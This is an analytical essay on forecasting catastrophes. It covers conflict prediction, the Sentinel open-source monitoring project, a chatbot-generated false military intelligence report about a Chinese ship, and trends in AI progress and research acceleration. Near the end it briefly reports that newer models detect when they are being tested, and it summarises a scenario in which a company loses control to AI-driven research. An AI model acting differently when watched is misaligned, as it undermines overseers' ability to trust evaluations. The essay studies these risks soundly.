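Like the Brier score, the challenge's main score barely rewards forecasters for recognising the risk of a rare disaster. If a peaceful district has a 1 per cent chance of a massacre that kills 1,000 people, a forecaster who gives exactly those odds has an expected score of 9.9, while one who predicts no deaths has 10 (lower is better). At the level of grid squares, the rule that forecasts no deaths anywhere was hard for the other simple rules to beat, though it is worthless as a warning.

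*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares two forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival model that looks for similar patterns in past conflicts predicted eight such squares. The example was chosen for the paper that presents the rival model, so it is weak evidence that the rival is better in general. But it shows how a forecast can identify a dangerous region while adding little to a map of the previous year's deaths.

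When a model is used for warning, its developers should report crises caught, false alarms and lead times separately for places that have been peaceful for some time, perhaps two years, even if the model's overall score is high.

### Emergencies with no past cases

A model that learns from past crises can't be trained on a kind of crisis that has never happened. Analysts can only put the new danger into a broader class and hope that it has the same kinds of causes as the rest of that class. The task force model offers some support for this approach, because the same four variables helped predict both civil wars and the overthrow of democracies.

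But the variables did not matter equally for civil war and harmful regime change. Conflict in at least four neighbouring countries multiplied the odds of civil war by about 17, but in the main sample it made almost no difference to the odds of harmful regime change. Discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war and had no significant effect on regime change. Someone who had studied only civil wars would have expected both variables to matter for regime change, and would have ranked some countries wrongly. Nobody could discover such a mistake in advance if the emergency were of a truly new kind.

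Looking for critical slowing down seems more promising because it requires past data on the system but not records of earlier collapses. But someone first has to decide which system to watch and what to measure. Scheffer and colleagues, quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), say that researchers may discover the thresholds of systems that tip repeatedly, such as lakes. Elsewhere, they offer early-warning signals for cases where there is already "reason to suspect the possibility of a critical transition". The method also needs a normal state that the system returns to. A quantity that has been growing all along, such as the number of fields with a fungus or the abilities of AI systems, has no such state, so forecasters fit trends to it instead.

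Lenton (2011) distinguishes between knowing that an event could occur, judging that it is becoming more likely, and forecasting when it will happen. A scenario can show that an unprecedented emergency could occur. Slower recovery could support the judgment that it is becoming more likely, if the system has a long record and the pressure on it builds gradually. Forecasting a date would require much stronger assumptions, as the gap between 12 and 28 years in the example above suggests.

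Simulation can sometimes provide a probability when there is too little historical evidence to estimate one. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a study that used a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation and a technique for finding rare outcomes without running the model millions of times. The study estimated a 15 per cent chance of a partial collapse over the next 100 years, caused by random changes in the flow of fresh water. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model represents the ocean's response to fresh water. Climate scientists can check such models against evidence from the distant past, when ocean circulation was at times substantially different, but analysts modelling a newly invented weapon would have no comparable evidence.

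## Monitoring open sources with language models

Statistical models need figures already collected in a consistent form, but the first sign of a new disease or weapon is more likely to appear in text, such as a nurse's post about an odd fever or a paragraph in a provincial newspaper. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can sort huge amounts of such text in many languages and flag items for people to judge.

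Sentinel, the small private group behind the war-game tool described earlier, has worked this way since 2024. One of its founders, Nuño Sempere, also co-founded Samotsvety, a team that won a major forecasting competition by a wide margin. The other founder, Rai Sur, is a software engineer.

### From two million items to a weekly brief

In 2024, Sentinel's software processed about two million news items a week. By November 2025, when the founders asked for donations in rai and NunoSempere's *Sentinel* (2025), the software also monitored Twitter and had started on Reddit. The founders hoped to add machine translations of Chinese military and state media, and to follow about 100,000 Reddit forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases and social unrest. As an example of what they wanted to find, they linked to an online discussion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in Cuba.

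A cheap model makes the first pass, and more expensive models examine what is left. The founders estimated that a shallow reading would cost about 50 cents a forum. A pass over all 100,000 forums would cost about $50,000, as much as they hoped to spend on model use in a year. At the time they were spending about $500 a month.

Five part-time forecasters, who together cost about $85,000 a year, then decide which developments could turn into a catastrophe and how likely that is. They publish their conclusions in a weekly brief. News that breaks at a random time would appear in the brief three and a half days later on average, so the group also posts on Twitter.

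The forecasters' time determines how strict the filter must be. If each of them can look at 400 items a week, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes an item, the team can look at 2,000, and the software has to discard the other 999 in every thousand. This is a problem for weak signals, because a post about three feverish people in one village looks much like the items the filter should discard. To keep it, the software would have to connect it with similar posts from neighbouring villages before discarding any of them.

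Reading a sample of the discarded items gives only limited assurance that the models are not missing important ones. If someone read 1,000 discarded items and found nothing important, up to 0.3 per cent of the rest, or 6,000 items a week, could still matter (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). A better test would be to add early reports of recent, little-known emergencies to the stream and count how many the models kept. The emergencies would have to be more recent than the models' training data, or the models might recognise them.

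The founders want their forecasters to spend less time on Twitter and more time deciding what the software should look for, which would let a small team monitor more. But forecasters who read Twitter directly sometimes notice things the software missed, and they would catch fewer of these if they spent less time reading it.

### The case for watching at short range

Sentinel's founders argue that fast-moving dangers are best caught close to the event. Much work on preventing catastrophes relies on forecasts of the world several years ahead, and errors in those forecasts may go unnoticed for years. Long scenarios also depend on many assumptions, and an unexpected factor can invalidate any of them. For instance, public anger about data centres' water use might slow AI down in a way that a detailed forecast of the technology would leave out. The founders also expect AI to make dangers more frequent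 and faster, so they think a group working in days and weeks will notice things that people producing annual studies can't.

The forecasting tournaments support part of this argument, since forecasters' errors shrank steadily as the deadlines approached. But a late warning is useful only if a quick response is possible. The founders' favourite example is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned American pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic to ask which had vaccine doses, and published the answers. The volunteers were able to start producing useful results within days because companies had already spent most of a year developing and testing the vaccines. Short-range monitoring therefore can't replace slower preparation for the same danger, and works best alongside it.

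Sentinel meant to provide the quick response itself. In 2024 it recruited a reserve team of ten people who would step in when the forecasters raised the alarm, for example by building a website, gathering data on the spot or contacting officials. The founders gave this work less attention in 2025 because they were short of money, and Sentinel now describes the team on its website as "somewhat inactive". The founders' plans included a $100,000 fund that they could spend within 24 hours, and three drills for $45,000.

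For now, Sentinel mostly depends on its readers to act. Its brief had 3,936 subscribers in November 2025, up from 552 a year earlier, and the founders say they include US government staff and employees of the leading AI companies. None of these readers is obliged to act on its warnings. Sentinel has an audience but lacks the official standing that American warning officers had, though the agencies' own experts could easily ignore those officers.

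### A score but no hit rate

The founders report a Brier score of 0.1777 for Sentinel's forecasts, but say it is unclear what to compare this with, because they don't choose questions by difficulty.

How much skill the score of 0.1777 reflects depends on how often the events in the questions happened. Lower scores are better. If 23 per cent of the events happened, someone who answered 23 per cent every time would score about the same. If only 5 per cent happened, someone who always answered 5 per cent would do much better, scoring about 0.05. If about half happened, someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25, which is clearly worse than 0.1777.

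Even an excellent Brier score would not measure how well the scanning works, because it covers only the questions the team thought to ask. Calculating a hit rate would require an independent list of emergencies, including any that Sentinel never mentioned. In their appeal, rai and NunoSempere give no hit rate or count of false alarms. They list analyses of Israel's strike on Iran, H5N1 bird flu and a possible clash between the US president and the Supreme Court, but they don't compare any earlier warning with its outcome. The Iran analysis was a rapid response written after the strike.

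They estimate that, with full funding, Sentinel would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. They acknowledge that this may be too optimistic because it is their own estimate. The top of the range is more than 25 times the bottom, and there is no record of past warnings that could narrow it.

Outsiders could test Sentinel's scanning software fairly easily. They would define a class of smaller emergencies, such as every coup and every outbreak that killed more than 100 people, and list all the cases over two years. They would then search the archived briefs for the first mention of each one and compare its date with that of the first report from a news agency such as Reuters. Finally, they would count the warnings that were not followed by an emergency. This would show whether the software finds emergencies before news agencies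 report them, but not whether Sentinel can foresee a global catastrophe.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People change their plans when they read forecasts about themselves, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on the forecast. Sceptics of machine prediction argue that human affairs will therefore remain hard to predict, however much text the machines process.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome in such a way that no published figure would be correct. Suppose a bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing this month without help from the central bank. The central bank will step in if a respected monitor publishes a figure of 20 per cent or more, and its help would cut the chance to 2 per cent. If the monitor publishes 30 per cent, or any other figure of at least 20 per cent, the true chance falls to 2 per cent. If it publishes 2 per cent, or any other figure below 20 per cent,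 the central bank does nothing and the true chance stays at 30 per cent.

The monitor should still publish 30 per cent, because doing so probably saves the bank, even though the forecast will look wrong 98 times in 100. A more worrying possibility is that depositors read the forecast before the central bank acts and start the run it describes. In that case, a private telephone call would have been safer. Sentinel's warnings are mostly public, and its website lists wider distribution among its main needs. With about 4,000 subscribers, it is unlikely to influence a bank's depositors, but the danger would grow with its readership.

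The objection applies less to detecting events that have already happened. If an outbreak has already infected 200 people, reporting it does not change that fact. Its future spread is harder to predict, partly because people who hear about it will stay at home.

### The Chinese ship

Governments also want faster analysis from language models. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy for an "AI-first" military that included an initiative to speed up the use of intelligence. A few months later, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, as CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for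 false intelligence report*.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. It came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story. The analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot and asked about it. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo.

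CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was commercial, somebody presumably gave it the classified material, which would be a separate, serious breach. A former senior official told CNN that the difference matters little for quality, because the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

The analyst had AI write up the chatbot's answer in the usual format for such reports, then sent it out. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake, and called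 off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The analyst didn't catch the error, and the people who planned the boarding relied on the report until the operation was well advanced. If anyone reviewed the report before it went out, they missed the error too. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but CNN's sources said that organisations use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying their output.

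Schuler's account doesn't include the analyst's exact question or explain what prompted the late check. The reason for the check matters a great deal, because the system worked, though uncomfortably late, if a rule required someone to examine the evidence before any boarding, but it was luck if one officer happened to be suspicious. CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say whether the chatbot confused civilian equipment with a similar weapons part or invented the connection. Better reference data would help with the first mistake but might not prevent the second.

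Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story, which rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in that region, did not immediately respond either. Ornedo (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that a Defense Department official told the Daily Beast only that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

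Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which also cites reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The senators offered no independent evidence about either case. They want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee that its analysts will never make a mistake. It would be more practical to require a second person to read the original evidence before anyone boards a ship.

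American intelligence has made this sort of mistake without AI. In 1993, US officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One of CNN's sources said AI lets people "get to a bad idea faster," and in the 2026 case the chatbot may have mostly added speed and polish.

### Errors that get past the filter

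The mistake in the ship report began with one analyst and one manifest. A system that scans millions of items has many more chances to make the same kind of mistake, and its filter makes the problem worse.

Suppose Sentinel's software misreads one in 10,000 of the two million items it processes each week, or 200 items. If half of those errors make a dull item look alarming, the filter will pass those 100 items to the forecasters, because it selects alarming items. If only 20 items that week matter, the forecasters will receive five false alarms for every real signal, even though the software read 99.99 per cent of the items correctly. The filter will also drop any alarming items that the software misreads as dull, so the forecasters will never see them.

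Adding sources makes this ratio worse. Doubling the number of items would double the number of misreadings, but probably not the number of real signals, because the existing sources will already have covered most important events. If the number of real signals rose from 20 to 24, the forecasters would face more than eight misreadings for each real signal. The four extra signals could still justify the added misreadings if one of them was an early sign of a pandemic.

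Forecasters can catch most misreadings by opening the original item. Checking all 120 items at five minutes each would take ten hours a week, which a team of five can manage. They lose this protection if they read only the software's summaries, as a busy official would.

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose the software finds 40 posts about a strange fever in a port and summarizes them as "numerous accounts of an unexplained illness". If 38 of the posts repeat one message from a man whose cousin works at the hospital, there are at most three independent accounts, and one of them is second-hand. Spoor found the same circular reporting in the NATO corps, but a model can reduce it to one confidently worded sentence within seconds.

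A short claim can also depend on several uncertain steps. An analyst who says a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme must be right about what the item is, whether it is aboard, whether it suits weapons better than civilian use, and who will receive it. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole claim has a 41 per cent chance of being true. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell it from a claim that is 95 per cent certain. A useful summary would link each step to the original text and include the number of eyewitnesses and a probability for the whole claim.

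Some of the errors will be deliberate. Schuler also reports that the AI company Anthropic had disrupted an Iran-linked user who employed its Claude models to build software for tracking US naval forces from public information, including the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast. A navy that knows about such software can switch off its transmitters or broadcast false positions. Similarly, anyone who knows which forums Sentinel reads could plant a rumour there, and language models make it easy to write the rumour in 40 different styles. Opening the original posts would not expose the rumour, because the posts would all exist, so the forecasters would have to check it outside the forums, for example by telephoning the hospital concerned.

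That sort of check takes time, which is scarce in an outbreak that doubles every three days. There was much more time in the case of the ship, because a cargo vessel at 15 knots travels only 15 nautical miles in the hour it might take someone to read the manifest.

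## Why sudden advances in AI are hard to foresee

AI developers keep better records of progress than anyone keeps of the events leading up to a revolution. They measure each large model in much the same way during training, and outside groups test most models after release. Some of these measurements have changed regularly enough to be forecast a year or so ahead. It is much harder to predict what a model with a given result will be able to do, or when its abilities will start to matter to a hospital or an army.

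### What the trends measure

A language model first learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts it to give more weight to the right one. Developers call this stage pretraining. They track it with the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, on text the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*pᵢ*)

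Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. This is the logarithmic score forecasters use, applied to tokens instead of events, and lower is again better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a second stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and are rewarded for success. Those gains can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came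 from reinforcement learning.

A second trend, closer to practical use, is the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), measures how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is nearly eight doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months.

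METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly 10-fold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Starting from 14 and a half hours in February 2026, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month in early 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one.

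So an analyst can extrapolate the next model's loss, if its developer trains it in a similar way, and the average length of task it will manage. Neither trend shows which particular abilities the model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), and it is hard to think of a counterexample.

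### How a steady curve produces a jump in use

A smooth improvement can make a useless tool useful quite suddenly. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, might halve its errors per step every year. Its task might have 100 steps, and one uncorrected error would ruin it.

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
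| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% |

An engineer who tracks errors per step sees them halve every year, but a manager who wants to hand over the whole task sees two years of failure and then a rise in the success rate from 2 to 61 per cent over three years. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes will do better than this, but forecasters would have to predict that ability too.

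How soon AI becomes useful for a task also depends on how often the user can accept failure. Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 14 and a half hours with 50 per cent reliability, but only tasks of about one hour with 80 per cent reliability. If these task lengths double every three and a half months, a company that needs 80 per cent reliability would have to wait about 13 months longer to use AI for the same task than a user who can accept 50 per cent. A hacker may not need to wait, because failed attempts can do little harm to the hacker, and five independent tries at a task with a 50 per cent success rate will produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. An official who judges the danger by what careful businesses are doing with AI could therefore recognise it a year late.

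Researchers debated such jumps in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, a narrower meaning than Kerbel's. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, where scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Under exact-match scoring, a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

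Later work gave some support to both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Partial credit does make some performance curves easier to extrapolate, provided the researcher knows in advance what to give credit for. It is less useful for judging consequences, because one wrong digit in an account number can still send a bank transfer to the wrong account.

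### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the estimates of extinction risk described earlier, also asked about nearer events in AI. The institute checked those answers in 2025. These are the average probabilities that participants had given to what happened by the middle of that year:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
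| Top score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so the forecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. General caution about technology doesn't explain the error, since participants expected more progress in some climate technologies than occurred.

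People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which may have made sudden advances in AI harder to foresee. Forecasters' usual preference for the status quo may also have contributed. In politics, the status quo is that the current president stays in office, but in AI it is a rate of improvement, so a forecaster who expects scores to stay near their present level is predicting that progress will stop.

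Specialists made a similar error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, METR estimated that one leading company was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

Forecasts of later events have also changed. In February 2026, a simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's research *Notes*, predicted that 99 per cent of AI research would be automated by about 2032. In November Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. The two forecasts used different methods and data, and nobody can judge their accuracy yet because neither date has arrived.

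Predictions of faster progress are often too vague to score. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. He gave no probability, so the absence of such an attack doesn't refute his claim. The record shows that forecasters who gave numbers underestimated the speed of progress on several important questions, but it doesn't show that the boldest predictions were right.

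### When each doubling comes sooner

A trend that has been regular for years can still change speed, especially if AI helps to build the next AI. If a capability doubles in six months, each later doubling could also take six months. Each could instead take 10 per cent less time than the one before, because better models speed up research, or 10 per cent more, because the easy ideas have gone.

| Doublings completed | 10% faster each time | Steady | 10% slower each time |
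| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 11.4 | 12 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 18 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 30 | 36.6 |
| 10 | 39.1 | 60 | 95.6 |

After three doublings, the accelerating case is less than two months ahead of the steady one, a gap that a single delayed product launch could hide. After ten doublings, it is almost two years ahead of the steady case and nearly five years ahead of the slowing one.

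In the accelerating case, *n* doublings take 6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 60 months, so the formula allows an unlimited number of doublings within five years. In reality, shortages of chips or electricity, or the time experiments take, must eventually slow the doublings, and the first three give almost no indication of when.

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this feedback by interviewing employees and examining internal data. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October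 2025 as in the preceding period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling in the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She attributes progress to better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

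Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. She raises the figure to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. She writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

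The agreement between the figures of ten and twelve provides only limited confidence, because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The extrapolation also depends on every part of the feedback loop holding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the three steps of the feedback loop separately. Better models have to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and the research has to produce better models. He found much stronger evidence for the first step than he had expected. On the second, a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power blocks any gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still limit progress later. He changed his view only slightly on the third. He thinks the loop may or may not compound, but that even without compounding,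 full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast.

Others dispute how much of the speed-up came from AI in the first place. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but companies also use computers to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more of this research compute as its researchers became more productive. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

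software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Making labour four times as productive would by itself make progress 2.1 times as fast. Quadrupling research compute as well would make it four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is included.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so perhaps Anthropic merely got the same one-off gain later. METR's estimate fits this fairly well, since it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

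Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on every measure. A single straight line was the best fit for an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such tasks, so the acceleration may be partly confined to the skills developers were training.

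Anthropic's new trend should stay straight if a one-off change caused it, and steepen again if the cause is compounding feedback. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell which is right, and by the time there is enough data, much of the lead time may be gone.

### Loss falls seven times faster

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the figures and proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share. Two days later, METR published its analysis of the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

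The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss, with a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The probability of a typical correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year at the old rate and rises by about 17 per cent a year at the new one.

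A forecaster who had extended the line from 2022 to 2025 would have missed the steeper rise that followed. It is less clear whether that rise marks a new era. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. On this reading, OpenAI was working through a backlog that it could clear only once. The line would then flatten even if AI contributed as much to research as before.

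The measurement may also be faulty. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve may be an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a newer model splits the same passage into 10 per cent fewer tokens, its loss per token is 11 per cent higher even when it predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change of that kind around 2024 would make the earlier progress look flatter than it was, and the later fall look steeper by comparison.

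Even if the loss figures are sound, they don't track usefulness closely. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indices did not.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. METR's hypothesis is that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, or working longer, before they answer. It appeared in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. An office that watched only loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models, while one that watched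 only capability indices would have seen nothing unusual in OpenAI's pretraining this year. Watching both would catch more changes but also produce more false alarms.

### Seven months early

A clear recent jump in a dangerous ability came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at attacking software that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

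Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested that judgment against public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

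A security planner who extrapolated the trend would have expected this level of skill in November, seven months after it arrived in April. The trend covered only about 15 months, so the error was nearly half as long as the record. Planners who extrapolate from so little data have reason to give a range of dates.

Opinions differ on whether this was a break. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In the newsletter post *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos fits the trend given its size and the time that had passed. On this view, the break was effectively the renewed ability to build larger models, and cybersecurity skills had crossed a threshold where they became frightening. This is a sensible account of what happened, but a forecaster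 could have used it beforehand only by knowing how large a model Anthropic was training.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws but could rarely write an exploit that let them run any code they liked on the target. Mythos Preview could often write one. Because an attack requires both skills, improving the weaker one makes the whole attack possible, even if the stronger one hardly changes.

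The evidence of a jump in finding software flaws is much weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program whose code many tools had already checked, and produced four false positives.

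### What outsiders cannot see

Companies use their best models before they release them. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months while capability doubles every three and a half months, the best public model is less than half as capable on that measure as the one its staff are using. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding its unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that reading hard to defend.

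Inspection only partly closes this gap. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers can check METR's figure of 1.9 against the published scores, but they must largely trust its judgment about the causes.

Companies can also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but it would have led readers to think the margin was wider than it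 was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Tests also become less useful once several models score near the maximum, because they can't show which model is better or by how much. Progress then seems to slow even if the models are still improving. The maximum may be well below 100 per cent. Epoch AI's researchers treated 65 per cent as a perfect result on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real flaws, because its creators thought that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allowed a full attack. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at first looked about equal, partly because both scored near the maximum on the tests used to compare them. The difference became visible only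 when harder tests were available.

Newer models can also increasingly detect when their behaviour is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will act elsewhere.

### Fast models and slow organisations

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote a scenario in which one generation of AI makes a company's research two or three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. Staff feel that explosive growth has begun, and competition pushes the company to hand more of the research to AI until the company loses control. Wasil and colleagues asked the US government to treat such feedback as plausible but not certain. The scenario's first stage resembles METR's findings about Anthropic, although METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the later stages remain hypothetical. Like Kuran's passage on the Arab states, the scenario described a mechanism officials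 could prepare for without predicting when it would occur.

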